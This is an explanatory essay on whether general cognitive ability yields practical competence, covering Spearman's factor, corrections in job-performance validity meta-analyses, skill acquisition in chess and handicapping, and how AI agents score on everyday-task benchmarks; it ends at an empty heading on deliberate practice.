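# Whether general cognitive ability brings competence at practical tasks

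## What do general ability, practical competence and transfer mean?

General ability, which psychologists also call g, GCA or GMA, is what is common to performance on many different mental tests. Practical competence is narrower. It means doing a particular job to the standard that its users accept, under the conditions in which the job is done. People with high test scores tend to do well at school and at work, but an agent can reason well and still be bad at a particular job. In 2025 a version of Gemini Deep Think, an AI model from Google, scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, a summary of a Stanford University report. In November 2026 Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, tested twelve newer models on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of 100 everyday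 errands. One errand required a plan that kept a child's school pickup covered, and 422 of the 531 attempts failed on that point. Some of the twelve were small, cheap models, and an answer that never mentioned the pickup also counted as a failure. But even the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed only 62.5% of its attempts on the whole set.

### Spearman's finding and the common factor

The study of general ability began in 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared children's school results with their performance on simple tests of the senses. At a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow, he played pairs of tones and had each boy write down which was higher. He took the boys' ranks in Classics, French, English and mathematics from the school's examinations, corrected them for age, and calculated correlations. A correlation is a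 number from -1 to 1. It is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when a boy's place in one doesn't help predict his place in the other. The four school subjects correlated with one another at 0.71 on average. More surprisingly, pitch discrimination and musical talent each correlated with the school subjects at about 0.56.

Spearman tested whether one common element could account for all of this. If two groups of abilities share only one thing, the average correlation between the groups, divided by the square root of the product of the average correlations within them, should equal 1. For the boys who took music lessons, the two musical abilities correlated at 0.40, so the calculation was 0.56 / √(0.40 × 0.71), which is slightly more than 1. A check by another method gave 0.96, and Spearman settled on 1. But when he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, the same formula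 gave only 0.86. Squaring this gives 74% in common, leaving about a quarter peculiar to Latin or to French. He concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw on some common function "(or group of Functions)", and he did not discuss the nature of that function in the paper.

These ratios come from only a couple of dozen schoolboys. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* recounts how later psychologists had to add group factors, such as fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge, between the single tests and the general factor at the top. The positive correlations themselves, which psychologists call the positive manifold, have held up very well. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes replications across many cultures and populations.

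Factor analysis is a family of methods for reducing a table of such correlations to a few underlying dimensions. For example, suppose three tests, of vocabulary, arithmetic and pattern-finding, are each scaled so that their variance (the spread of people's scores) is 1, giving a total variance of 3. Every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. We want the weighted sum of the three scores that has the largest variance. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise we could increase the variance just by using bigger weights. Since the tests have equal variances and correlations, the best weights are equal, 1/√3 each.

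Each of the three scores has a variance of 1, and the correlations between them add 2 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 3, so the plain sum of the scores has a variance of 6. The weights divide this by 3, so the weighted sum, which statisticians call the first principal component, accounts for 2 of the 3 units of variance, or two thirds. Two further components account for half a unit each. If the tests were uncorrelated, the first component would account for one third, no more than any single test.

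With only three tests the share comes out high. For k tests that all correlate at r it is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k, so ten tests at 0.5 give 55%, and ten at 0.4 give 46%. Real batteries of tests fall in that region: *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the first component at 40–60% of the variance in people. (For language models *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) put the general factor at 66%.)

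Factor analysis in the strict sense counts only the variance that tests share. If a single factor produces all the correlations in the example, each test must correlate with that factor at √0.5, about 0.71, because the correlation between any two tests is then 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. The factor accounts for half of the variance, whereas the principal component accounts for two thirds because it also includes some variance specific to individual tests. Two papers can therefore report different percentages for the same data and both be correct.

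### What the factor is, and what may lie behind it

The general factor summarises differences between individuals. It exists only in how scores vary together across many people, so it cannot be extracted from one person's scores. For the same reason, it leaves out whatever all the test-takers have in common. Everyone in a typical sample can hold a pencil, follow instructions and recognise a face. The tests may well depend on some of these abilities, but they do not show up in the correlations because people in the sample hardly differ in them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* similarly argues that the theory of g explains individual differences well but does not explain how the cognitive system is built or how it develops.

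Many psychologists have nonetheless read the factor as a single capacity inside each person that drives performance on every task. The correlations alone cannot establish this, because other explanations fit them equally well. A single common cause could produce the correlations of 0.5 in the three-test example. According to the sampling account, the same correlations could arise if each test drew on a hundred small, independent mental processes of equal weight and any two tests shared fifty of them, even though no single process has to contribute to every test. A third account, mutualism, holds that abilities help one another grow. For example, a child who reasons well works out the meaning of more words, and a larger vocabulary makes further reasoning easier. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) describes work by van der Maas and colleagues in which a simulated network of such abilities produced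 a general factor, although none was built into the network.

Some evidence bears on which of the three accounts is right, but not enough to settle it. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reports an objection to sampling from the psychologists Jensen and Eysenck, who noted that some very narrow tests track the general factor closely. This is odd if a test does so by drawing on many processes at once. They also pointed to obviously related tests that correlate only modestly, such as repeating a list of digits forwards and backwards. Mutualism has some support from *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, which followed 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested most of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies at the start gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned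 better at the start gained more vocabulary. A model in which the two abilities feed each other fitted these changes better than a single-cause model did. This is moderate support at best, because the study covered only one cohort and two abilities and did not assign anyone to training. All three accounts may be partly true.

Which explanation is correct matters a good deal for any agent that is not a person. If a single mechanism underlies all mental performance, strengthening it should improve every ability together. If the correlations arise because human abilities overlap or develop together, they are partly specific to humans. An agent that was built and developed differently could then reason very well and still lack abilities that nearly always accompany good reasoning in people.

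### Competence, tacit knowledge and transfer

Competence depends on what the user will accept, so it is harder to define than a test score. In another ShellBench task, a user wants one restaurant for a dinner with friends that evening, and a short note naming the files that support the decisive facts on budget and timing. The answer is in a folder of 180 files, where an old web page lists one restaurant as open but an email shows that a private party has booked it. Of 531 attempts, 522 picked the right restaurant, but only 152 met every requirement, and 331 failed only because the note did not name the right files. Most of those 331 notes would satisfy someone who just wanted a place to eat, but this user had also asked for the sources, so the work was incomplete.

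A model's score therefore depends on the standard used to grade it. When Koc and colleagues regraded the same work without the requirements about naming sources and setting aside outdated records, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7%. On OpenAI's quite different benchmark of everyday tasks, the model scored 80%, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, which carries a CNN report. The standard also includes how reliably the model must succeed. Astra attempted each ShellBench task three times. It succeeded at least once on 75.1% of tasks but all three times on only 48.8%, though Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, cautions that some of this variation may come from the AI model that did the grading. One success in three attempts may be enough for a draft that a person will check, but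 it is not enough for paying invoices.

Part of a worker's competence is tacit knowledge, which is know-how gained by experience that the worker cannot fully put into words. A baker can feel that dough needs more water, and a nurse may notice that a patient looks wrong before any reading has changed. No newcomer, however clever, can learn all of this from a manual, and ordinary reasoning tests do not measure it.

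Transfer is improvement on one task that results from learning another. Psychologists call it near transfer if the tasks are alike, as when a car driver learns to drive a van, and far transfer if they are not, as when chess lessons are supposed to help with school mathematics. The line between near and far is a matter of judgement, and much of the disagreement about transfer comes from drawing it in different places. The positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others, is not evidence of transfer. People who are good at arithmetic tend to have large vocabularies, but this doesn't mean that a month of arithmetic practice will teach anyone new words.

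### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about intelligence and competence often mix up three questions: whether people with more general ability do a job better on average, whether general ability is enough without experience of the job, and whether improving one skill improves others.

General ability can predict how well people will do a practical task after training, but it isn't enough to make them competent at it. Suppose a flying school gives forty new students a set of reasoning tests and then sixty hours of lessons, after which the students with higher test scores tend to get better grades for their landings. Psychologists call the correlation between a test score and a later measure of performance a validity coefficient, and here it would be positive. But if the student with the highest score had flown alone before her first lesson, she would very probably have crashed,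 even though her general ability was the same then as after the sixty hours.

There is no contradiction in this, because all forty students had the same sixty hours of lessons, so the lessons could not contribute to the differences between them. The correlation would be the same whether the lessons were vital or worthless. A correlation among trained people is therefore not evidence about untrained people. The top student may well need fewer lessons than her classmates, but that is a claim about how fast she learns, which requires a different kind of data.

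The flying school's records don't measure transfer either. To find out whether flying lessons improve people's gliding or algebra, a researcher would have to give the lessons to some people and not others, preferably chosen at random, and then test both groups on gliding or algebra.

### How a language model is trained and becomes an agent

The same questions arise with AI models, for which training takes the place of experience. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, a program feeds it text from books, web pages and computer code, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The program then adjusts the numbers to make the piece that actually came next a little more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text and has absorbed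 much of what people have written about their jobs. Tacit knowledge, which people could not write down, reaches it indirectly if at all. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Developers also teach models to use tools this way. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, its researcher Zhiqing Sun explained that the company had created hard tasks requiring two kinds of web browser and a command line, so that the model would learn how and when to use each tool (Lee 2025, *ChatGPT Agent*).

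Even then, the model only turns text and images into more text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions (Koc and colleagues call it a harness). For instance, the model writes a request to open a file, the scaffold opens the file and adds its contents to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. A model that uses tools this way over many steps is an agent.

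A benchmark score thus depends on the scaffold, the settings and the grading as well as the model. The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* predicts that small changes to any of these would reorder the top five on most benchmarks. In ShellBench, the scaffold mattered little across all eleven models, which ranged from very weak to very strong. The choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in pass rates, and the choice among five scaffolds for 0.36%. Among the five best models, however, the model's share fell to 65.6% and the scaffold's rose to 16.5%, which is enough to change which model ranks first.

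## How well do intelligence tests predict job performance?

For years, psychologists' standard estimate of how well intelligence tests predict job performance was a validity coefficient of 0.51. It came from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter that compared 19 ways of choosing employees. Their follow-up, *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004), ranked general ability above every other ability, trait or disposition, and above job experience, as a predictor of performance within an occupation.

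Later work has lowered the figure twice. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the twentieth-century evidence in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021) and estimated the validity at 0.31. Sackett's group then pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people in all, and estimated it at 0.22 in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023). Sackett and his co-authors admitted that they had used the older methods themselves and taught them to their students.

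The raw correlations between test scores and job performance averaged 0.28 in the studies behind the 1998 figure of 0.51, 0.24 in Sackett's reanalysis, and 0.16 in studies from this century. Researchers then adjust these figures upward to correct for unreliable ratings of performance and for the narrow range of people who get hired. Most of the drop from 0.51 to 0.31 comes from a difference in how the correction for range was made.

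### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Much of the older evidence comes from the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of 12 tests that the US Employment Service used to guide jobseekers towards suitable work. The service ran more than 700 studies of it over several decades. In most of them, staff tested people already working in a particular job, and supervisors rated them on a standard form. For jobs of medium complexity, the test scores and ratings correlated at 0.28.

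Ratings are a noisy record of performance. When two supervisors rate the same workers, their ratings typically correlate at only 0.5 to 0.7, and psychologists call this correlation the reliability of the ratings. Suppose it is 0.60, the value that Hunter assumed. If real performance produces whatever the two supervisors agree on, and the rest is noise, then performance accounts for 60% of the variance in the ratings. The ratings therefore correlate with performance at √0.60, or 0.77, and any test will correlate with the ratings at only 0.77 times its correlation with performance. To undo this, we divide:

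corrected validity = observed validity / √(reliability of the ratings)

For the GATB studies this gives 0.28 / √0.60 = 0.36.

Researchers disagree about how reliable job performance ratings are. A National Academy of Sciences panel that reviewed the GATB in 1989 preferred a reliability of 0.80, while many meta-analyses (statistical summaries of multiple studies) use 0.52. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, went back to the original GATB reports, found 39 studies in which more than one person had rated the workers, and got an average of 0.70. The choice has only a moderate effect on the corrected correlation. An observed correlation of 0.25, the average for all jobs in the older GATB studies, rises to 0.28 if reliability is 0.80 and to 0.35 if it is 0.52.

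Two supervisors may disagree because they see different parts of the work, in which case some of what the formula treats as noise is real performance. They may also agree for bad reasons, such as both liking the same cheerful employee, and the formula cannot remove an error they share. Sackett and colleagues acknowledge that a minority of psychologists reject this use of agreement between raters, but both sides of the main dispute accept it.

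### Correcting for range restriction

Suppose a warehouse tests 200 applicants and hires the 100 with the best scores. A year later it can compare scores with performance for those 100 only. Their scores all lie in the upper half, so differences in ability have less room to show, and the correlation comes out lower than it would if the warehouse had hired everyone. This is range restriction. To correct for it, we need U, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. If r is the correlation among those hired, the standard formula is:

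corrected validity = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

Hunter estimated that scores among people in a given job were spread 0.67 times as widely as among jobseekers, which makes U about 1.5. With r = 0.36, this gives 1.5 × 0.36 / √(1 + 1.25 × 0.13), or about 0.50. Hunter's unrounded figures gave 0.51.

The problem with the 0.67 is that the GATB studies had no record of who had applied for each job, so Hunter pooled the workers from all the jobs and treated their spread as the spread among applicants. The National Academy panel objected that people who apply for one kind of job are more alike than the whole workforce. The difference turned out to be fairly small. When Sackett and a colleague measured real applicant pools in 1994, the spread was on average only 10% narrower than in the workforce. Lowering U by 10% would bring the 0.50 down to about 0.46.

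Sackett and colleagues have a stronger objection. About 80% of the GATB studies were concurrent, meaning that researchers tested people who already had the job. In the remaining, predictive studies they tested applicants, but the employers never saw the scores. No employer in either group had hired on the GATB. They had hired on something else, perhaps an interview, and this would narrow the range of ability only to the extent that the interview happened to pick out able people. If the hiring method correlates with ability at r, and hiring narrows the spread on that method to a fraction s, the spread of ability falls to:

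√(1 − r² × (1 − s²))

If an employer interviews applicants and hires the better half, s is 0.60. If the interview correlates with ability at 0.5, the spread of ability among those hired is √(1 − 0.25 × 0.64), or 0.92 times the spread among applicants. The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find between ability tests and other hiring methods were around 0.5. For the spread to fall to Hunter's 0.67, employers' own methods would have had to correlate with the test at 0.8, with only one applicant in twenty hired. It is hard to believe that hundreds of ordinary employers all did this.

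Other researchers have estimated the same ratio for the same battery. Salgado and Moscoso applied Hunter's method to a larger set of reports and got 0.77 for jobs of medium complexity. In 2014, Berry and colleagues calculated it within three ethnic groups and got an average of 0.88. A later set of 264 GATB studies gave 0.94. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to Hunter's 0.36 with each ratio.

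| Spread among workers as a share of the spread among applicants | Source of the estimate | 0.36 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Hunter | 0.50 |
| 0.77 | Salgado and Moscoso | 0.45 |
| 0.88 | Berry and colleagues | 0.40 |
| 0.94 | Later GATB studies | 0.38 |

Researchers can base the ratings correction on cases where two people rated the same worker. But the correction for range restriction depends on the spread of scores among applicants, which is usually missing, so researchers have to estimate or assume it. A different assumption can change the result by more than a tenth.

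Similar problems affect other meta-analyses. One from 2003 by Salgado and colleagues covered 120 European studies and raised validity from 0.29 to 0.40 to correct for unreliable ratings, and then to 0.62 to correct for range restriction. Only 20 of the studies supplied a value for U, and 78% of all the studies were concurrent and probably had little restriction to correct. For about half of those 20, the researchers had inferred U from the share of applicants hired, which assumes that employers selected on the test alone. Sackett and colleagues checked this method using the SAT, an admissions test, at 174 American colleges that admitted 62% of applicants on average. The method implies a U of 1.54, but the actual average was 1.2.

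Sackett and colleagues therefore made no range correction to any of the four sets of studies they combined. Correcting only for unreliable ratings, they found correlations of 0.32 in the older GATB studies, 0.27 in the later ones, 0.40 in the European studies and 0.28 in a smaller set of British studies. The average, weighted by the number of people, is 0.31. It rises to 0.36 if one assumes the lowest common reliability and the most range restriction they considered plausible.

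### The case for a higher figure

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) dispute the reasons for not correcting concurrent studies for range restriction in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*. Sackett's group reply in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they favour correction whenever the necessary information exists. Their objection concerns meta-analyses, where the original studies often don't record how employers chose the people who were later tested.

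Missing information doesn't show that the restriction was small, though, and two other defenders of the tests argue that it was not. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, points out that employers select for ability even without giving a test. They ask for qualifications, which depend partly on ability, and hold interviews in which quick thinkers do well. People also tend to move into jobs that match their ability. Workers in any one occupation therefore vary less in ability than the general population.

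This is true, but I doubt it can rescue Hunter's figure.

If an employer uses two selection methods that each correlate with ability at 0.5 and with each other at 0.3, together they correlate with ability at about 0.62. Hiring the half of applicants who score best on the two combined would still leave about 87% of the original spread in ability. People also drift towards suitable jobs before they apply, which narrows the range of ability among applicants as well, but measured applicant pools are only about 10% narrower than the workforce.

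Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, argue that the whole workforce was the right comparison group. The Employment Service used the GATB to advise unemployed people on which jobs to seek, so its "applicants" could be almost anyone. This is a fair point, because the right group depends on how the test is used. An employer needs the test to predict performance among the people who apply, while a careers adviser needs it to predict performance among everyone who might take up the job. The second group is more varied, so the correlation in it should be higher. But a 10% narrowing before application and an 8% narrowing at hiring give a combined ratio of 0.83, which raises the correlation from 0.36 to about 0.42. Cucina and Hayes know of no solid explanation for a ratio as low as 0.67. They also think people judge their own ability too poorly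 to sort themselves into jobs by it, which is hard to reconcile with Kulikowski's argument.

Critics of Sackett and colleagues take their best evidence on range restriction from a 1980 meta-analysis of clerical jobs, in which observed validity averaged 0.23 in predictive studies and 0.21 in concurrent studies. If predictive studies had much more restriction than concurrent ones, as Sackett and colleagues suppose, their observed correlations should have been lower. The similar averages suggest that the two kinds of study had similar restriction, but it could have been slight in both.

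Kulikowski also objects that 0.51 and 0.31 cover different jobs, since Hunter's figure was for jobs of medium complexity and Sackett's is for all jobs. Judging roughly from the GATB figures, dropping the range correction lowers 0.51 by about 0.15, to 0.36. Including all jobs lowers it by about 0.04 more, to 0.32, and adding the other studies brings it to 0.31.

Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, including Hayes and Oh, argue in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025) that the evidence supports continued use of the tests in hiring and admissions. On the evidence so far, Sackett's side has the stronger argument about range restriction, and 0.51 is too high an estimate of how well the tests predict supervisors' ratings among applicants. The tests' defenders have a stronger case when they question the ratings themselves.

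### Harder jobs and better measures of performance

Supervisors' ratings are easy to collect, but a supervisor may rarely see the work, or may reward people for being pleasant and helpful. Other measures of performance correlate more strongly with ability. Cucina and Hayes report that reasoning tests based on formal logic correlated with supervisors' ratings at only 0.17 before any correction. The same kind of test correlated at 0.46 with performance in training and in work simulations, where people do imitations of job tasks. Applying both corrections raises these figures to 0.27 for ratings and 0.60 for training and simulations.

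Hands-on tests, in which an examiner watches people do tasks from their job, are better evidence because they are less like another written exam. Using older data that Hunter had collected outside the GATB programme, Cucina and Hayes calculated a validity of 0.49 for hands-on tests and 0.27 for supervisors' ratings. Each figure comes from over 3,000 people, and neither includes the disputed range correction. A separate analysis of four branches of the US military gave 0.44 for the general entrance test, after a range correction. The contrast was larger in the US Army's Project A, with 0.15 for ratings and 0.65 for general soldiering proficiency. However, the proficiency score included written tests of knowledge, which probably share something with any ability test besides soldiering skill.

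Sackett and his colleagues object that hands-on tests show what people can do when they try their hardest, whereas employers also care about what they do day to day. Cucina and Hayes reply that people in these studies often know the results are for research only, and may not try their hardest. They add that measures of temperament also predicted soldiers' proficiency, with a correlation of about 0.25, which suggests that motivation still played some part. Even if the objection is right, the hands-on results matter a good deal, because being able to do the tasks is a large part of practical competence, and general ability predicts it considerably better than it predicts a supervisor's opinion.

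Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 figure for training was 0.56, which relied on the same range correction as their 0.51. But later results from the armed forces, which corrected for range in other ways, are close to it. The validity was about 0.55 among 26,097 people at ten US Navy training schools, and the entrance test had a validity of 0.44 for final school grades among more than 224,000 service members. General ability predicts well how people learn a job, and what they learn probably accounts for much of the link between ability and job performance.

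Tests also predict performance better in complex jobs than in simple ones. Hunter sorted jobs by how their holders deal with data and with things, and reported validities of 0.56 for highly complex jobs, 0.50 for medium ones and 0.39 for simple ones. In 2008 Schmidt and colleagues applied a newer formula for range restriction and raised these to 0.68, 0.62 and 0.50. The levels depend on the disputed correction, but the order probably doesn't. Salgado and Moscoso found less spread in ability among workers in highly complex jobs than in simple ones, so the correction raises the figure for complex jobs a little more. With their range restriction ratios of 0.71 and 0.78, a correlation of 0.30 would become 0.41 in complex jobs and 0.37 in simple ones. This difference accounts for only a small part of Hunter's gap of 0.17. Supervisors also agree less when they rate people in complex jobs, so using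 a single reliability for all jobs makes the gap look smaller than it is.

Given the effect of job complexity, the low figure for this century is puzzling. As Cucina and Hayes note, work in the United States has moved from manufacturing towards jobs that need more knowledge, which should have made general ability more important. Supervisors may now give more weight to teamwork and helpfulness, which ability predicts less well than it predicts performance on core tasks. If so, the tests may predict performance on those tasks as well as they ever did, but we cannot tell from the average of 0.22 whether this is the explanation.

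### Interviews, work samples and tests of job knowledge

The lower estimates also changed the ranking of hiring methods. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by fixed rules. A work sample is a task from the job, such as repairing a pump, and a job-knowledge test measures what a candidate already knows about the work. The table gives the 1998 estimates beside the revised ones from Sackett and colleagues. The last column shows how much the true validity varies between settings, as a standard deviation.

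| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Variation between settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Measures closely tied to the job now predict performance better than tests of general ability, although the advantage of work samples is too small to mean much. Cucina and Hayes point out that job-knowledge tests correlate with general ability at about 0.50, so an employer who replaces an ability test with a knowledge test is still partly testing ability. The estimate for structured interviews comes from fewer than 8,000 people, compared with almost 89,000 for ability tests, and it varies more between settings. Kulikowski adds that a manager has to develop a structured interview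 for each job, whereas an ability test is ready to use and works for applicants who know nothing yet about the job.

Employers usually combine several selection methods, so the value of an ability test depends on what it adds to the others. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) examined combinations of six methods and found that leaving out the ability test generally reduces validity little or not at all. Ability may still matter to the work, since the other methods may already measure much of what the test would have.

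### What the figures mean for one person

A correlation of 0.22 or 0.51 is hard to picture, but we can turn it into a probability. Suppose test scores and job performance are both normally distributed, and jointly so, meaning that they follow the usual bell curve together. Someone scores in the upper half on the test. The chance that this person is also in the upper half on the job is:

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

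To derive the formula, we write performance as r times the test score plus √(1 − r²) times an independent quantity that stands for everything else. If we plot the test score against that quantity on the same scale, people scatter evenly in every direction around the centre. People in the upper half on the test fill one half of a circle around that centre, and people in the upper half on the job fill another half, tilted relative to the first. The two halves overlap by an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing this by π, the angle of a half circle, gives the formula.

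The chance is 57% at a validity of 0.22, 60% at 0.31 and 67% at 0.51, compared with 50% without the test. These percentages are also how often the higher scorer of two people picked at random turns out to be the better worker. At 0.49, the validity for hands-on tests, the figure is about 66%.

A test can be useful to an employer who hires many people even at the low validity figure of 0.22, because small advantages add up over hundreds of hires. If a firm takes the top tenth of a large pool of applicants on such a test, their average performance will be about 0.39 standard deviations above the pool's average. With a validity of 0.51, the gain would be 0.90 standard deviations.

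They are much less useful for predicting how any one of those hires will perform. About one person in 44 scores at least two standard deviations above the average. At a validity of 0.22, a person who scores exactly two standard deviations above it has about a 33% chance of performing below average on the job. That chance is 26% at a validity of 0.31 and still 12% at 0.51. General ability predicts job performance, and predicts it better when the work is complex and performance is measured by a direct test of the tasks, but a very high score does not guarantee even average performance on any of these estimates. As with the student pilots, these odds apply only to people who have had the normal training.

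## How does ability become skill, and when does experience count for more?

Psychologists who study work mostly think that general ability improves performance by speeding up learning. Able people learn the facts and procedures of a job sooner, and this knowledge makes them good at the work. An army mechanic, for instance, has to know which faults make an engine overheat and in what order to check for them.

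Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986), in *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance*, tested this account on 1,474 people from four studies, all soldiers working as tank crew, tank repairmen, supply specialists or cooks. They used path analysis, in which the researcher draws arrows to show which variable is supposed to affect which, and then estimates the strength of each arrow from the correlations. If ability acts on performance both directly and through job knowledge, then:

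correlation of ability with performance = direct effect + (ability → knowledge) × (knowledge → performance)

If ability improves performance only through job knowledge, the correlation between ability and performance should equal the correlation between ability and knowledge multiplied by the correlation between knowledge and performance. Among the soldiers, ability and job knowledge correlated at 0.46, and experience also had a direct effect on knowledge. *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance* (Hunter, 1986), a review of hundreds of studies, put the correlation between job knowledge and performance at 0.80. Multiplying the two gives 0.37. In 1988, Schmidt and others studied the soldiers again and found that ability correlated with work samples at 0.38 to 0.42 among those with up to five years in the job, so knowledge could account for nearly all of the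 link. This is only a rough check, because the 0.80 comes from other studies. Hunter credited job knowledge with much of ability's predictive power, but not all of it. In civilian jobs he found a far higher correlation between ability and knowledge, 0.80, though he may have reached it with generous corrections like those behind his 0.51.

Path analysis estimates the strength of causal links but doesn't establish their direction. Soldiers who do well may get more interesting assignments and learn more from them, and a written test of job knowledge is partly a test of reading. *The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship* tested the ability and job knowledge of two hundred undergraduates before they dispatched trucks in a computer simulation, so their performance in the simulation couldn't have affected their test scores. Knowledge predicted performance better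 than ability did, and it mediated the effect of ability. However, the study didn't assign students to different levels of knowledge, so other differences between them may have affected the results.

### When ability matters most

If ability works through learning, it should matter most while there is a lot to learn. In 1988 the psychologist Phillip Ackerman divided learning a skill into three stages, each of which depends on a different ability. Someone learning to type must first understand the keyboard and remember which finger goes where. General ability matters most at this stage because, as Taatgen (2001) explains, the learner needs an adequate mental picture of the task. With practice the rules turn into quick routines, and perceptual speed (how fast a person can compare simple things such as letters) becomes more important. Finally the movements become automatic, and speed of movement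 limits performance.

The theory applies fully only to consistent tasks, where the same signals always call for the same actions. Typing is consistent because the keys stay in the same place, but a lawyer's next case may be unlike the last. As people gain practice, general ability should therefore matter less in routine work but remain important in work that keeps changing.

Early laboratory experiments on simple movement tasks agreed with Ackerman's theory, but the evidence from real jobs is mixed. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) describes a test of the theory that used the GATB data. When the researchers treated simple jobs as the consistent ones, the correlation between intelligence and performance fell with experience, as predicted. When they instead used jobs that require a high tolerance for repetition, the correlation rose slightly. Even among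 the most experienced workers, it averaged 0.25 before correction. An earlier analysis of 16,058 workers from the same programme found a correlation of 0.20 among people with more than ten years in the job. Many of the worst performers had presumably left by then, which would reduce the correlation.

*Ability determinants of complex skill acquisition* describes a complex laboratory task in which ability became a better predictor of performance as training went on. Voelkle, Wittmann and Ackerman (2006) reanalyzed a study of simulated air traffic control in *Abilities and skill acquisition*, and note that research has not found a consistently strong correlation between ability and skill acquisition. The correlation may depend largely on whether "acquisition" means the level of skill or the gain in skill. Suppose a more able trainee starts at 60 points and a less able one at 40, and both gain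 20 points over a month. The first trainee is ahead at every session, so ability could predict the level of skill throughout without predicting the gain.

### Handicappers and chess players

The best-known case of skill without high ability comes from a 1986 study by Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker of 30 men who regularly bet on horses. They classed 14 of the men as experts at handicapping, which means working out each horse's chances from its record. The experts had an average IQ of 100.8 and the others 99.3, both close to the population average of 100. According to the abstract of the paper, *A Day at the Races*, some racegoers with low IQ scores combined many variables in extremely complex ways to pick winners.

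Two years later Detterman and Spry reanalyzed the data and found that IQ did correlate with success at picking the top horse, at 0.35 among the experts and -0.25 among the non-experts. Correcting for unreliability changed these figures to 0.59 and -0.42. Corrections that large imply a reliability of only about 0.35, so the measure was mostly noise. The samples are also too small for firm conclusions. With 14 people, an observed correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.2 to 0.7, and the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. The reanalysis undermines the claim that IQ makes no difference at the track, but not the more modest finding that men of average IQ became expert handicappers.

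Chess offers much more data and an objective measure of skill, the Elo rating, which rises or falls with the result of each tournament game. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies covering 1,779 people. Four kinds of mental test correlated with chess skill at 0.24 on average, which a later correction reduced to 0.22. Numerical ability had the strongest correlation, at 0.35, and visuospatial ability had the weakest, at 0.13, which is surprising for a board game. Measures of chess-specific knowledge and skill usually correlate with ratings much more strongly; in one study, the correlation was 0.68.

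The correlation between chess skill and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) was 0.33 among unranked players and only 0.10 among ranked ones, after the same correction. The gap might mean that experience replaces ability, but it could also come from differences in age or in how the researchers measured skill. Nearly all the unranked players were children and nearly all the ranked players were adults, and the researchers used chess puzzles to measure the first group's skill and ratings to measure the second's.

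Burgoyne and colleagues add that the ranked players varied less in skill than tournament players generally, with a standard deviation of 148 rating points instead of 200. Correcting for this with the range-restriction formula from the previous section raises the correlation only from 0.10 to about 0.13. In the studies that reported full IQ scores, the players' average was about 120, but the spread of their scores was almost the same as the general population's.

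In two small studies of the board game Go, elite Korean players had average IQs of about 93, some eight points below the comparison groups. The players also had about a year less schooling, which may explain part of the difference. In a larger study of 263 players, fluid reasoning had an average correlation of 0.27 with the ability to choose good moves, and this didn't change significantly from beginners to professionals. However, fluid reasoning didn't correlate with the players' rank.

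Hambrick and colleagues counted 15 studies that tested whether ability matters less as expertise grows, including the handicapper study, the chess meta-analysis and the larger study of Go. Three, including the chess meta-analysis, found that it does, ten did not, and two were unclear. Many of the ten were too small to detect such a change. In one study of a simulated operation, spatial ability correlated with skill at 0.39 among 48 less experienced surgeons and 0.02 among 45 experienced ones, but even this difference was not statistically significant. A change did appear in a study of geologists, in which 67 people with different amounts of training mapped the bedrock of a real landscape. Good spatial ability improved the maps only of those who knew less geology, probably because the others could recognise a formation without visualising it from scratch.

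### The dispute over deliberate practice

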